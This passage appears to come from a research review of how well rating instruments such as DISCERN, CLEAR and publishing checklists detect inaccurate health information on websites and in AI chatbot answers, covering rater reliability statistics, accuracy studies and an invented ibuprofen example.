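For the self-help members, ρ is 0.23, so a panel reliability of 0.8 would require k = (0.8 × 0.77) / (0.23 × 0.2) ≈ 13.4, or 14 raters. The confidence interval around 0.23 gives a range of 11 to 18. Six information providers or four members of the expert panel would be enough. The 13 self-help members in the final test would have had a reliability of 0.795 as a panel, so their average scores were far more dependable than their kappa suggests. Averaging doesn't help a single patient reading a leaflet, but it could help a company that pays many people to rate the same answer.

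The calculation treats kappa as single-rater reliability, which is reasonable when kappa is weighted by the square of the gap between ratings. *Quality assessment of dry eye educational videos on Xiaohongshu*, a study of videos on a Chinese social media platform, reports this kappa as 0.636 and the single-rater ICC as 0.638 for the same scores. The ICC for the average of the two raters was 0.779, as the formula predicts. Other weights usually give a lower kappa, in which case 14 would be an overestimate.

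The assumption can fail badly with plain kappa. In *Reliability of Health Information on the Internet* (Craigie, Loader and colleagues, 2002), five doctors from one specialist unit graded replies in an online patient group on a six-point scale from "evidence based, excellent" to "possibly dangerous". Their kappa was only 0.24, even though they had designed the scale themselves, but plain kappa counts neighbouring grades as complete disagreement. Cronbach's alpha, which estimates the reliability of the five doctors' combined score, was 0.78, which implies a single-rater reliability of about 0.41. For a combined reliability of 0.8, the formula gives 13 doctors if one starts from kappa and six if one starts from alpha.

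Raters also have to work separately. If they see one another's scores, their errors stop being independent and extra raters add less information. The experts who scored the osteoporosis leaflets reached 100% agreement after a discussion, but only their agreement before the discussion measures reliability.

Averaging doesn't remove errors that raters share, because ρ includes everything about a text that moves their scores in the same direction. Suppose half of the 0.23 comes from the accuracy of the texts and half from polished writing, and that the two are unrelated. One rater's scores would then correlate with accuracy at √0.115, or 0.34, and the average of 14 raters would correlate at 0.64. With a million raters, the panel's reliability would be almost perfect, but the correlation with accuracy would be only 0.71, its upper limit. If polish accounted for all of the 0.23, a larger panel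 would only measure polish more precisely. The agreement figures can't show how much of the 0.23 comes from accuracy.

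## Did instrument scores track the accuracy of health websites?

Instrument scores tracked accuracy fairly well in one small study. Three Australian consumers rated 24 depression websites with DISCERN, and they tended to give higher totals to the sites that agreed more with a clinical guideline. Griffiths and Christensen had each scored the sites against depression guidance from the Centre for Evidence Based Mental Health in Oxford, giving one point for each of 20 guideline items that a site correctly endorsed. They averaged their scores, which correlated at 0.94, so this reference standard was at least consistent.

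| Measure of the website | Correlation with the guideline score |
|---|---|
| DISCERN total, average of two health professionals | 0.80 |
| DISCERN total, average of three consumers | 0.62 |
| Google PageRank | 0.59 |

If a measure's scores and the guideline scores both follow bell curves and have correlation r, the measure ranks the better of two randomly chosen sites higher with probability 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π. That probability is about 71% for the consumers' scores and 80% for the professionals', compared with 50% for guessing at random. These figures are rough because the guideline scores bunched near the bottom of the scale.

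The figure for PageRank is 70%. Three people using a handbook and 15 questions therefore did about as well as a score that Google supplied for free and that can be calculated without anyone reading the site. The comparison may slightly overstate PageRank's performance, because the sample had equal numbers of sites from each PageRank level and so included more sites with very high or very low scores than a random sample would.

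With only 24 sites, the 95% confidence interval around the correlation of 0.62 runs from about 0.29 to 0.82. Across that range, the consumers' scores would explain between 8% and 67% of the variance in guideline scores.

Adding more consumers would not have helped much. The three agreed well enough that their average had a reliability of about 0.90, by the formula for panels. Dividing their correlation of 0.62 by the square root of 0.90 gives 0.65, the correlation expected from an unlimited number of similar consumers. One consumer alone would have managed about 0.56. Most of the gap between the consumers and a perfect score therefore came from things they all missed or all overrated.

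Individual questions varied a lot in how strongly they correlated with the guideline score. For consumers, the question about dates had the weakest correlation, at 0.18, which is indistinguishable from zero in a sample this small. The question about relevance had the strongest, at 0.68. The same two questions were the weakest and strongest for professionals, at 0.37 and 0.88. In both groups, the relevance question alone correlated more strongly with the guideline score than the total of all 15 questions did.

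That is awkward for an instrument meant to work without specialist knowledge. Anyone can check a date, but the relevance question, as Griffiths and Christensen describe it, includes whether the treatment recommendations are realistic or appropriate. A depression specialist will answer that partly from what she knows about treating depression. The consumers had all experienced depression, so they may have known something about it too.

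The consumers' DISCERN scores also correlated more strongly with their satisfaction with the sites than with the guideline scores. The correlations with satisfaction were 0.74 and 0.85 for the two consumers whose figures Griffiths and Christensen give in full. People who liked a site may have scored it generously on everything. They may also have liked the better sites, and one consumer's ratings give some evidence for that. The 15 sites this consumer called trustworthy had an average guideline score of 5.4, compared with 0.6 for the nine called untrustworthy. But how attractive consumers found a site had no clear relation to its guideline score. The study can't separate the two explanations, because the same people rated both satisfaction and quality, and each rating could have influenced the other.

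Griffiths and Christensen warned that with correlations of about 0.6, some good sites would be rejected and some bad ones accepted. They doubted that individual patients would spend the time DISCERN takes, and thought it better suited to consumer organisations that compile lists of recommended links.

### False statements about breast cancer

Elmer Bernstam of the University of Texas and his colleagues used a different reference standard, the presence of false statements. They ran 15 breast cancer searches on five search engines and collected 343 web pages, and two clinicians independently checked each page for accuracy. The team also recorded whether each page met 15 quality criteria. These included the author's credentials, references and an editorial review process (HealthDay), as well as the author's name and the dates the page was created and last changed (Medical Xpress, 2008).

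The clinicians found 41 false statements on 18 pages, or 5.2% of the total. None of the 15 criteria reliably identified those pages, alone or in combination. The web address ending, the search engine, and whether the link was an advertisement did not reliably identify them either. The number of criteria a page met explained 1.6% of the variance in whether it contained a false statement. Bernstam told Medical Xpress that consumers learn to look for an author's credentials and affiliations, "but none of this ensures accuracy".

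The 1.6% makes the criteria look worse than they were. When only one page in twenty contains an error, even a fairly good predictor explains little of the variance. The underlying correlation was −0.128, and with 18 bad pages out of 343 it corresponds to a gap of about 0.58 standard deviations, so the pages with false statements did meet fewer criteria on average. If half of all the pages had contained errors, the same gap would have explained about 8% of the variance. Given one page with a false statement and one without, the number of criteria would point to the right one about 66% of the time. That isn't far below the consumers' 71% on depression sites. (The calculation again assumes bell curves, and 18 pages is a small number to base it on.)

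The criteria would still have been close to useless to a reader. If she distrusted the half of the pages that met the fewest criteria, she would avoid about 13 of the 18 pages with false statements, but also about 159 pages with none. That means 92% of the pages she distrusted would contain no false statements. Because so few pages contained false statements, a checklist would have to be far more accurate to avoid this problem.

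The subject of the page was a far stronger clue to its accuracy. On pages that discussed complementary and alternative medicine, the odds of a false statement were 15.6 times the odds on other pages. For example, if 2% of the other pages contained false statements, about 24% of the alternative-medicine pages would. A lay reader can easily see whether a page recommends herbs or special diets for cancer. Walji, Sagaram and colleagues point out in *Efficacy of quality criteria to identify potentially harmful information* that many of these therapies need no prescription, so false information about them may be more dangerous. But this clue doesn't help readers judge a page that discusses only ordinary drugs.

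### Credentials, logos and links

Some visible features do seem to indicate accuracy, though not the ones that consumer guidelines emphasise. Fallis and Frické (2002), in *Indicators of accuracy of consumer health information on the Internet*, examined 100 web pages about treating a child's fever at home. They compared each page with a checklist based on authoritative sources, classed it as "more accurate" or "less accurate", and then looked for features that were more common in one group than in the other.

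The HONcode logo, an organisation's web address (such as one ending in .org) and a copyright notice were associated with accuracy. Accuracy was not associated with naming the author or with the author having medical credentials. Neither advertising nor a lack of recent dates was associated with inaccuracy, although consumers learn to treat both as bad signs.

Fallis and Frické expressed the strength of each feature as a likelihood ratio, a measure that doctors use for diagnostic tests. It is the share of accurate pages that have the feature, divided by the share of inaccurate pages that have it. If 40% of accurate pages and 10% of inaccurate pages display a logo, the logo's likelihood ratio is 4. A feature equally common in both groups has a ratio of 1 and does not help tell them apart.

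The ratio shows how far a reader should change her mind. The rule, as UNMC's *Introduction to Likelihood Ratios* puts it for diseases, is that the odds after the test equal the odds before it multiplied by the ratio:

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

If half of all pages are accurate, the odds that a page is accurate are 1 to 1 before she looks and 4 to 1, or an 80% chance, once she sees the logo. If only a fifth of pages are accurate, the odds are 1 to 4 before she looks and 1 to 1 after, so a page with the logo is as likely to be inaccurate as accurate. A missing logo multiplies the odds by 0.67 (60% divided by 90%), which lowers the chance of accuracy from 50% to 40%. The change is small because most accurate pages in the example don't have the logo either.

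A reader who finds several good signs can multiply their likelihood ratios only if the signs are independent among accurate pages and among inaccurate ones. The three signs from the fever study probably aren't independent, because an established charity is likely to have an organisation's web address, a copyright notice and the staff to apply for a seal. After the first sign, the other two therefore add less evidence than their ratios suggest.

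Griffiths and Christensen found a similar cluster. Depression sites with a legal disclaimer had an average guideline score of 7.0, compared with 1.2 for sites without one. Sites with a privacy policy averaged 6.4, compared with 1.9. A privacy policy is unlikely to improve advice about antidepressants, but the researchers note that some organisations may be more likely to produce both good content and legal pages.

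Links between websites were a mixed indicator of accuracy. PageRank correlated with the guideline score for depression. In *Consumer health information on the Internet about carpal tunnel syndrome*, Frické, Fallis and colleagues (2005) reached a similar conclusion about that condition, in which a squeezed nerve makes the hand numb or painful. Orthopaedic surgeons judged the accuracy and completeness of 116 sites, and the team tested 29 possible indicators. A high Google rating and many incoming links were associated with accuracy, as was an unbiased presentation, which resembles DISCERN's Question 6. The author's or sponsor's medical credentials again were not.

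Fallis and Frické counted incoming links, but these were not among the three indicators that worked for fever. According to an excerpt from their paper in a mailing-list post by Whitney (2002), in *ABS*, the counts ranged from 0 to about 37,000, and more than 1,000 was treated as "many". Turning a range that wide into a yes-or-no feature discards most of the information in it, which could explain the difference. Luck could also explain it, since one or two of 29 useless indicators will appear to work when tested at the usual 5% threshold.

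The results for credentials are more consistent. Studies of fever, carpal tunnel syndrome and breast cancer sites all found that credentials were not a useful signal of accuracy. Depression sites that involved a health professional did have much better guideline scores than those that didn't, averaging 7.2 compared with 1.4. But having a professional help run a site is different from listing qualifications under an article, and people who sell dubious treatments can also have medical degrees.

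Kunst, Groot and colleagues (2002), in *Accuracy of information on apparently credible websites*, examined 121 sites about ankle sprain, emergency contraception, chronic lung disease, female sterilisation and heavy periods. They recorded whether each site gave its sources, gave dates, and indicated how strong the evidence was for its different claims. Sites with these features tended to agree better with published guidelines, but the correlations were only slight to moderate.

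One reason is that 113 of the 121 sites described their sources, so this feature could do little to separate good sites from bad ones. Charnock had raised the same objection to counting an author's name. Only 22 sites graded their evidence, so that feature had more potential to distinguish between sites, but a reader who insisted on it would have had to reject the other 99.

### How well does a DISCERN pass mark work?

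Consumers need help deciding whether to trust a website more than they need a correlation. Khazaal, Chatton and colleagues (2011) tested whether a high DISCERN score could identify good sites in *HON Label and DISCERN as Content Quality Indicators of Health-Related Websites*. They used the 388 mental health websites that the same research group had used to develop Brief DISCERN, the six-question version. The sites covered social phobia, bipolar disorder, gambling, alcohol, cannabis and cocaine.

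Three psychologists and three doctors had compared the sites with clinical guidelines or an expert consensus. Each site received a content score of up to 28 points for coverage and correctness. Khazaal and colleagues counted 20 or more as good, partly because schools and universities use a similar cutoff.

A statistical model that combined the DISCERN total with features such as readability and the type of site explained 44% of the variance in content scores. With the HONcode seal in place of DISCERN, the model explained 2%. The DISCERN model ranked a good site above a poor one 83% of the time, compared with 63% for the model with the seal. Sites with the seal had slightly better content on average (17.7 points against 15.9), but the difference was too small to identify good sites, and the model with the seal classed no sites as good.

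The DISCERN model passed 45% of the good sites and 4% of the others. A pass is therefore strong evidence, with a likelihood ratio of about 11 (0.45 / 0.04). About 30% of the sites were good, so a pass should raise the chance that a site is good to about 83%. Khazaal and colleagues report 77%, which implies a ratio nearer 8 but would still be useful to a reader.

A failing score is much less informative than a passing one. The pass mark catches 96% of the poor sites but also fails 55% of the good ones, so the likelihood ratio for a fail is 0.55 / 0.96, or 0.57, and a failed site still has about a 20% chance of being good. Losing half of the good sites matters little to a patient with many to choose from, but the same error rate is a problem for someone who has only a single leaflet from a clinic.

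The exact pass mark is also uncertain. Khazaal and colleagues describe it as a DISCERN score above 40 out of 80. But the 45% and 4% come from their model's predictions, and the model's published coefficients imply that a typical site would need a score of about 45 to pass. A simple cutoff of 40 would probably accept more good sites and more poor ones than these percentages suggest.

*Brief DISCERN, six questions for the evaluation of evidence-based content* reports similar but slightly weaker results. Its pass mark of 16 identified 35.7% of the good sites and wrongly passed 5.5% of the others, a likelihood ratio of about 6.5. Totals on the six questions correlated at 0.84 with totals on the full instrument, so the shorter version loses fairly little information.

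According to the same abstract, 98% of sites that pass are good and 83% of sites that fail are not. These figures can't both be true. Given the reported sensitivity and specificity, the first would be right only if 88% of all the sites were good, and the second only if 23% were. If the true share was between 23% and 30%, a site that passes has a 66% to 74% chance of being good, so a reader who believed the 98% figure would trust passing sites far too much.

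Brief DISCERN's developers also used the same 388 sites to choose the six questions and to test them. When researchers pick the questions that perform best in one sample, some of that performance is due to luck and won't repeat in another. The figures for Brief DISCERN are therefore probably somewhat optimistic, and the instrument needs to be tested on sites that weren't used to design it.

Results from individual studies of DISCERN have been less consistent than the pooled result suggests. Khazaal and colleagues note that the score predicted content quality in some of their six original studies but not in others. Griffiths and Christensen found three earlier comparisons of experts' DISCERN ratings with scientific quality. Two showed an association, and the third showed "no clear relationship".

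### Coverage and error

Much of the conflict arises because the researchers measured accuracy differently. Some gave points for correct statements, some counted false ones, and others combined the two.

| Study | What it tested | Reference standard | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Griffiths and Christensen | DISCERN | Guideline items that the site correctly endorsed | Correlation of 0.62 for consumers, 0.80 for professionals |
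| Khazaal and colleagues | DISCERN and the HONcode seal | Coverage plus correctness | DISCERN useful, seal not |
| Kunst and colleagues | Sources, dates and grading of evidence | Share of guideline statements covered | Slight to moderate correlation |
| Fallis and Frické | Visible features such as credentials and logos | Accuracy and completeness | Three features useful, credentials not |
| Frické and colleagues | 29 indicators, including links | Accuracy and completeness | Links and lack of bias useful, credentials not |
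| Bernstam's team | 15 criteria such as authorship and dates | False statements | None useful |

A guideline score and a count of false statements can rank the same websites differently. In an invented example, a short page about depression says that antidepressants often take several weeks to work and advises readers to see a doctor. Everything on it is true, but it endorses only two of the guideline's 20 items. A longer site endorses 15 but falsely tells readers that they can safely stop their tablets overnight. The longer site gets a much higher guideline score, but a count of false statements would rank the short page higher, as would most doctors whose patients were about to stop their tablets.

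The second site would also do well on DISCERN, because Questions 9 to 13 reward detail about treatment. DISCERN and guideline scores therefore correlate partly because both measure how much a site says about treatment. In the Australian study, the average guideline score was only 3.6 out of 20. A site earned no point for an item if it contradicted the guideline or didn't mention the matter, and sites probably lost many of their points by leaving things out.

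Kunst and colleagues' standard has the same property. They put a site in the lowest of three accuracy levels if it covered less than a third of the guideline's statements. Of the 121 sites, 50 were in that level, and some of those may have contained no errors.

Researchers often count completeness as part of accuracy. After reviewing 79 studies of health information on the web, Gunther Eysenbach and colleagues argued that web pages should not be judged on completeness because many sites deliberately cover one topic in depth, according to Digital Health. For example, a page about a drug's side effects should not lose marks for leaving out psychotherapy.

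The objection is fair, but counting only false statements also has a serious drawback. The ibuprofen answer to the man on warfarin would get a perfect score on a count of errors. It might also lose little on a general guideline score, since the bleeding risk would be one missing point among many. Neither standard directly measures what matters, which is whether the text omits something this reader needs before he acts.

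Researchers still combine accuracy with other aspects of quality. *Evaluation of the Accuracy, Credibility, and Readability of Statin-Related Websites*, a study of websites about cholesterol drugs, defines accuracy partly as giving a complete and unbiased picture.

None of the studies in the table compared DISCERN with a count of false statements, so they don't show whether a high DISCERN score protects a reader from false advice. The favourable results came from comparing DISCERN with standards that reward coverage, and the clearest unfavourable result came from comparing publishing criteria with errors. These results don't contradict each other, because both the instruments and the standards were different.

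Comparing instrument scores with accuracy takes a lot of work. Breckons and colleagues gave up on comparing 12 websites about breast cancer and complementary medicine with a reference standard, because the sites covered too many different things. Instead, a researcher rated each site with 12 instruments and checked whether the best and worst rankings matched common sense. Broadly they did, and most of the instruments produced similar rankings. But a company selling herbal medicines to cancer patients ranked level with Cancerbackup, a well-known British cancer charity, on the HONcode criteria, and well above it on a checklist called WEB FEET.

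The range of quality in each sample also affects the correlation. Griffiths and Christensen chose their sites to be varied, while Bernstam's team took whatever the search engines returned, and about 95% of those pages had no errors. If the depression sites had been half as varied in quality and the consumers just as careful, the correlation of 0.62 would have fallen to about 0.37. The first few results of a search are probably more alike than Griffiths and Christensen's sites, so someone comparing them should expect a correlation closer to 0.37.

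### Experts did most of the rating

Griffiths and Christensen's study is the only one in the table in which lay people applied an instrument, and it had three lay raters. The other studies show whether the criteria correlate with accuracy when researchers or clinicians apply them.

A rater's training makes little difference for publishing criteria, because a lay person can see whether a page has a date as well as a professor can. The finding that dates and credentials don't identify false statements therefore applies to lay readers too, even though it came from trained reviewers.

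The favourable results for DISCERN carry over less well because its questions let raters draw on their own knowledge. In the study of 388 sites, the same professionals completed DISCERN and scored the content, after training in the relevant guidelines. A psychologist who notices that a site is wrong about cocaine addiction may struggle to give it a high mark for balance. Khazaal and colleagues acknowledge this problem and say it is difficult to avoid, since raters have to read the text before they can score it.

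Griffiths and Christensen handled this better by scoring the sites against the guideline themselves and having two other professionals apply DISCERN. But those two were also experts in depression, which may be why their scores followed the guideline more closely than the consumers' did.

The professionals and consumers gave nearly the same average DISCERN score, about 38 and 36 respectively, but the consumers' scores varied much less. Based on the published figures, when the professionals scored two sites ten points apart, the consumers scored them only about five points apart on average. A site that the professionals scored at 60 ("good" on the usual bands) would have received about 47 from the consumers ("fair").

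## Do these instruments work on answers written by AI?

Several of DISCERN's questions are about features that take a publisher some work to provide, such as references, their dates and the address of a support group. A publisher who does this work may also have taken care to get the medical facts right. The evidence for that link was mixed for websites, and chatbots weaken the link further because they can add these features in seconds.

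| DISCERN question | What a high score suggests about a leaflet or website | What it suggests about a chatbot's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Aims | Someone planned the text for particular readers | The answer opens by restating the user's question |
| 4. Sources | Someone at least found the sources | The answer contains text that looks like references, which may or may not exist |
| 5. Dates | The reader can see how old the evidence is | The dates are only as dependable as the references they belong to |
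| 6. Balance | The publisher is probably not selling one treatment | The wording is even-handed, which costs a model nothing |
| 7. Further support | Someone chose an organisation and looked up its details | The answer names an organisation, perhaps with the wrong details |

For example, if a chatbot attaches references to 95% of its accurate answers and 95% of its inaccurate ones, the likelihood ratio for references is 1, so a reader has no reason to trust an answer more for having references.

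A user can easily change how an answer is presented, as Whittaker and Sun (2025) showed in *Quality and readability of chatbot responses to patient questions*. They put six questions from earlier studies to ChatGPT-4o, with and without an instruction to write at a sixth-grade reading level (for children of about 11). The instruction raised the average score on a 100-point reading-ease scale from 28 to 75. A user could ask for references, dates or a list of support groups just as easily.

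An even-handed tone can also mislead. In a *BMJ Open* audit of five chatbots, Nicholas Tiller and colleagues looked for answers that gave scientific and unscientific claims equal standing, according to BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*. If an answer presented chemotherapy and an unproven diet as reasonable cancer treatments, a lay reader might well rate it highly for balance and for making clear that there are alternatives.

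### Missing and invented references

Raters can give full marks on Question 4 without looking up any of the references. That was a reasonable shortcut for leaflets, which seldom cited made-up sources, but it is a bad one for chatbot answers, which cite them more often.

Tiller's team asked each chatbot for ten scientific references at a time. ScienceAlert reports that the median completeness score was 40% and that no chatbot produced a fully accurate list in 25 attempts. Some entries had the wrong authors or a broken link, and others were for papers that don't exist.

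The audit probably makes chatbots look worse than they now are in ordinary use. The team wrote its questions to push the chatbots towards misinformation, and ran the tests in February 2025 on models that were already ageing. *AI chatbots fail medical misinformation test, returning inaccurate and fabricated advice* (Hedrih, 2026) lists ChatGPT 3.5 and Gemini 2.0 among them.

Newer models have also invented references. In *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information*, the share of fabricated references ranged from 18% to 50% for ChatGPT-5.2 and from 10% to 58% for DeepSeek-V3.2. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no specific references for 70% of the questions. On Question 4 of DISCERN, an answer with no references scores 1, while an answer with ten neatly formatted but fabricated references can score 5, even though fabricated references are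 worse for the reader than none.

*Examining Artificial Intelligence Chatbots' Responses in Providing Human Papillomavirus Vaccine Information*, by contrast, reports no invented references. The four chatbots in the study linked only to real websites from reputable organisations and to peer-reviewed journals, although some of the links had stopped working. The findings may differ because a chatbot asked for exactly ten papers has to list ten, even if it invents some, whereas a chatbot that adds links when it finds them has no set number to reach.

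A lay evaluator can check whether a paper exists by searching for its title, but checking whether it supports the claim is much harder. *Quality and Readability of Four AI Chatbots Answering Search-Derived Patient Questions* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about the JAMA benchmarks, which give credit for a citation whether or not it supports the sentence it follows. DISCERN has the same weakness.

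### Two answers about ibuprofen

In an invented example, a woman who takes an ACE inhibitor and a diuretic for high blood pressure asks a chatbot whether she can take ibuprofen every day for an arthritic knee. The three drugs together can cause sudden kidney failure, and doctors call the combination the "triple whammy". All three can lower the pressure that the kidney's filters need to work. The diuretic reduces blood volume, the ACE inhibitor widens the vessels that carry blood out of the filters, and ibuprofen narrows the vessels that carry blood in.

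Imagine two answers that differ by one word. The correct answer warns that taking ibuprofen for months with her other medicines "is not safe for your kidneys". The wrong answer leaves out "not". Both also describe paracetamol as an alternative. A lay evaluator might score them like this:

| DISCERN question | What both answers contain | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Aims | An opening that states what the answer covers and for whom | 5 | 5 |
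| 2. Achieves aims | Everything the opening promised | 5 | 5 |
| 3. Relevance | Advice about her own knee and medicines | 5 | 5 |
| 4. Sources | References for the main claims, with a full list | 5 | 5 |
| 5. Dates | A date for every source | 5 | 5 |
| 6. Balance | An even tone and several sources | 5 | 4 |
| 7. Further support | Full contact details for an arthritis charity | 5 | 5 |
| 8. Uncertainty | A statement that people respond differently to painkillers | 5 | 5 |
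| 9. How treatments work | An explanation for each drug | 5 | 5 |
| 10. Benefits | Pain relief from each drug | 5 | 5 |
| 11. Risks | Stomach bleeding from ibuprofen, liver damage from too much paracetamol | 5 | 5 |
| 12. No treatment | Nothing | 1 | 1 |
| 13. Quality of life | Nothing | 1 | 1 |
| 14. Other treatments | A clear statement that there are others | 5 | 5 |
| 15. Shared decisions | Questions to ask her doctor about physiotherapy | 5 | 5 |
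| **Total out of 75** | | **67** | **66** |

Both answers are "excellent" on the usual bands. They differ by one point only if the evaluator finds the wrong answer a little too favourable to ibuprofen, and many people wouldn't. They score the same on question 11 because both mention stomach bleeding.

Expert raters would help less than one might hope. A pharmacist who spotted the error and scored the answer 1 for both balance and risks would still give it a total of 59, which counts as "good". She could mark the answer down in Question 16, the overall rating, but the 15-question total excludes that question.

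Leaving out references and dates can lower the score more than the error does. If the chatbot gave the correct answer without them, Questions 4 and 5 would each fall from 5 to 1 and the total would be 59, seven points below the wrong answer's total.

### How chatbots have scored

Whittaker and Sun's prompt experiment was a small part of a review that pooled 42 studies in which people scored chatbots' answers with DISCERN. The studies included 86 tests, each of one chatbot. The answers scored "good" or better in 49 tests (57%) and were below college reading level in only ten (12%).

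Whittaker and Sun selected studies that had measured DISCERN scores and readability, but did not require any check of accuracy, so the 57% is not the share of answers that were correct. The wrong ibuprofen answer would have counted as a success. The 57% also doesn't measure what patients thought, because where a study reported scores from several groups of raters, the review used only those from the most knowledgeable group.

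The way researchers asked their questions may also have affected the scores. In 31 of the 42 studies, they did not report their query protocol, such as whether they cleared the conversation between questions. A chatbot with the earlier questions still in its context may give fuller answers to later ones. In the tests without a reported protocol, scores rose with the number of questions, which explained 39% of the variance. But in the tests where researchers had probably cleared the history, scores fell as the number of questions rose.

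Whittaker and Sun also found no study that reported training its raters to use DISCERN, and they rated the certainty of the evidence "very low". A 2025 checklist, *Reporting guideline for chatbot health advice studies*, has since given researchers some help with reporting and includes a section on query strategy. Chen and colleagues followed the checklist, opened a new conversation for every question, and had their raters practise on about a tenth of the answers first.

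Their study exposed a different problem: people ask chatbots about many things besides treatment. The team put 17 questions about primary aldosteronism, a hormonal cause of high blood pressure, to four chatbots, and only two were explicitly about treatment. DISCERN has no "not applicable" score, so an answer got 1 point for each DISCERN question about treatment that it didn't address. An answer that explains perfectly what aldosterone is, and rightly says nothing about treatment, can get 35 points on Questions 1 to 7 and only 8 on the rest, for a total of 43, which counts as only "fair".

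The choice of questions can change which chatbot scores best. Copilot had the highest median score over all 17 questions (43) but the lowest on the two treatment questions (48.5). ChatGPT's median was 33 overall and 49 on treatment. Two questions are too few to rank chatbots by, but the 17-question ranking isn't a sound guide to treatment information either. Chen and colleagues state that higher scores do not establish greater accuracy.

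Ying, Zeng and colleagues (2026) did check accuracy in *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information*. They gave four chatbots 11 common searches about injuries to a band of cartilage and ligament in the wrist. Two orthopaedic doctors scored the 44 answers with DISCERN, and clinical experts separately looked for inaccurate or misleading statements.

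| Chatbot | Median DISCERN score (16 questions) | Answers with source links, out of 11 | Answers with an inaccurate or misleading statement, out of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 40 | 5 | 4 |
| Perplexity | 38 | 11 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36 | 0 | 4 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 | 35 | 1 | 0 |

The chatbot with the highest median DISCERN score made errors in four answers, and the one with the lowest made none. Links did not predict accuracy either, since ChatGPT almost never gave a source but made as few errors as Perplexity. This is weak evidence against DISCERN, because there were only four chatbots and no two differed significantly in their scores. But it does not support the idea that a chatbot with a higher score is more accurate.

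The doctors agreed well, with a single-rater ICC of 0.857, so careless scoring did not cause the mismatch. Part of the problem was that every answer got the same score on some questions. All 44 answers got 5 for relevance, as expected from software that responds to the user's own question, and all 44 got 1 for dates.

Agreement was lower in *Domain-Specific vs. General-Purpose Large Language Models in Orthodontics*, where raters who scored AI answers with a modified DISCERN had an ICC of 0.435. The raters in Ying's and Chen's studies had practised together on a sample of answers, which may explain some of the difference.

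DISCERN scores also go out of date quickly. *Evaluating the Reliability and Quality of Sarcoidosis-Related Information Provided by AI Chatbots*, a 2025 comparison of 11 chatbots, ranked Copilot last with an average of 35. A year later, Copilot had the highest median in both Chen's study and Ying's. ChatGPT-4o averaged 70 in the sarcoidosis study, but it was tested in Deep Research mode, which searches the web and writes a long report with citations. A patient who types a quick question into ChatGPT gets a very different text.

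### Patients, students and orthodontists

Most of these scores came from professionals. Kurt Demirsoy, Buyuk and Bicer (2024), in *How reliable is the artificial intelligence product large language model ChatGPT*, asked patients as well. Thirty adults seeking orthodontic treatment, 30 final-year dental students and 30 orthodontists used DISCERN to score the same four answers from ChatGPT. Average totals, out of 75, were:

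| Subject of the answer | Patients | Students | Orthodontists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear aligners | 57.2 | 51.7 | 47.4 |
| Braces behind the teeth | 58.5 | 51.5 | 47.8 |
| Less visible ("esthetic") braces | 58.3 | 52.4 | 47.7 |
| Disorders of the jaw joint | 57.8 | 49.6 | 45.9 |

Patients scored every answer about 10 to 12 points higher than the orthodontists did, enough to move all four from "fair" to "good". In the Australian study of depression websites, by contrast, consumers and professionals gave nearly the same average score. The orthodontists may have noticed omissions that patients could not see. They may also have been too strict with a text meant for beginners. Kurt Demirsoy and colleagues say they studied accuracy and relevance, but they did not compare the answers with a guideline or any other reference standard, so we can't tell from the scores which group was closer to the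 truth.

A constant 10-point difference would be fairly harmless, since anyone who knew about it could subtract ten points. It matters more whether patients score better answers higher than worse ones. This study could not test that because the four answers were too alike. The patients' average scores span only 1.3 points, and the orthodontists' span 1.9.

Totals differed far more between individuals than between the groups. The orthodontists' totals for the answer about the jaw joint, a topic in their own specialty, ranged from 20 ("very poor") to 75 (the maximum). The patients' totals for the same answer ranged from 40 to 75, with a standard deviation of 11.5.

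With a spread that wide, lay ratings would almost never reveal the error in the ibuprofen example. Suppose one group of patients scored the correct answer, another group scored the wrong one, and the true average scores differed by one point. By the usual sample-size formula, the study would need about 2,100 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

### Instruments made for AI answers

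Some researchers have adapted or replaced DISCERN. *Evaluation of the performance of large language models* used a version called DISCERN-AI to rate four chatbots' answers about multiple sclerosis. Its criteria are relevance, sources, dates, balance, additional sources, uncertainty and overall quality. Gemini met the first six and was rated "high" for overall quality, while ChatGPT was rated "medium" after failing on sources, dates and additional sources. Most of these criteria change meaning when a chatbot writes the text, and none of them is accuracy.

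With *CLEAR* (Sallam, Barakat and Sallam, 2023), raters directly score five items from 1 to 5: whether the content is sufficient, accurate, evidence-based, clear, and free from irrelevant information. The accuracy item fills the largest gap in DISCERN, but only for raters who know enough to judge it. The woman with the arthritic knee is asking the chatbot because she doesn't know whether ibuprofen is safe for her, so her score for accuracy would be a guess.

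No lay people took part in testing CLEAR. Two specialist doctors reviewed the wording, and 32 nurses, doctors, pharmacists and laboratory technologists, all of whom the developers knew, tried it on eight short statements. The developers wrote the statements and made some plainly false, such as a claim that large daily amounts of cinnamon cure high blood pressure. A rater who can reject that claim may still miss an error like the one in the ibuprofen answer, where everything else is sensible.

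Two of the developers then used the final version to score 20 answers, five from each of four chatbots. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.875 for ChatGPT-3.5 but 0.348 for Bing. They may still have disagreed little about Bing, because its answers averaged 24.4 points out of 25, and high chance agreement lowers kappa. Sallam and colleagues acknowledge that the tool needs further validation and that they did not compare it with established instruments.

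Lay raters are scarce well beyond CLEAR. In 51 of the 71 studies that Yang, Ko and Woo reviewed, all the raters were clinicians from a single specialty, and 20 of those 51 studies had only one or two raters. Three studies used only non-clinicians, a group in which the review includes anatomists and researchers. Nine used mixed panels, but some of the non-clinicians on them were researchers or students rather than patients. Only two studies relied on a validated instrument alone, while in 23 the researchers wrote their own scoring criteria.

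## Can lay people tell accurate AI medical answers from inaccurate ones?

Lay people can tell them apart to some extent. When researchers showed people advice about familiar complaints and asked them directly whether it was accurate, they rejected the bad advice a little more than half the time. But lay people mostly trusted worse answers about as much as better ones when the errors were in chatbots' ordinary answers.

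Much of the research asked people to guess whether a doctor or a chatbot wrote an answer, or to choose the answer they preferred. Neither task requires anyone to find an error. Suppose a doctor sends a curt, misspelt but correct reply about a swollen leg, and a chatbot sends a polished one that overlooks a possible blood clot. A patient might guess both authors correctly and prefer the chatbot's reply without noticing the omission. A nurse who couldn't tell which reply came from the chatbot might still notice it.

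### Accurate and inaccurate answers from GPT-3

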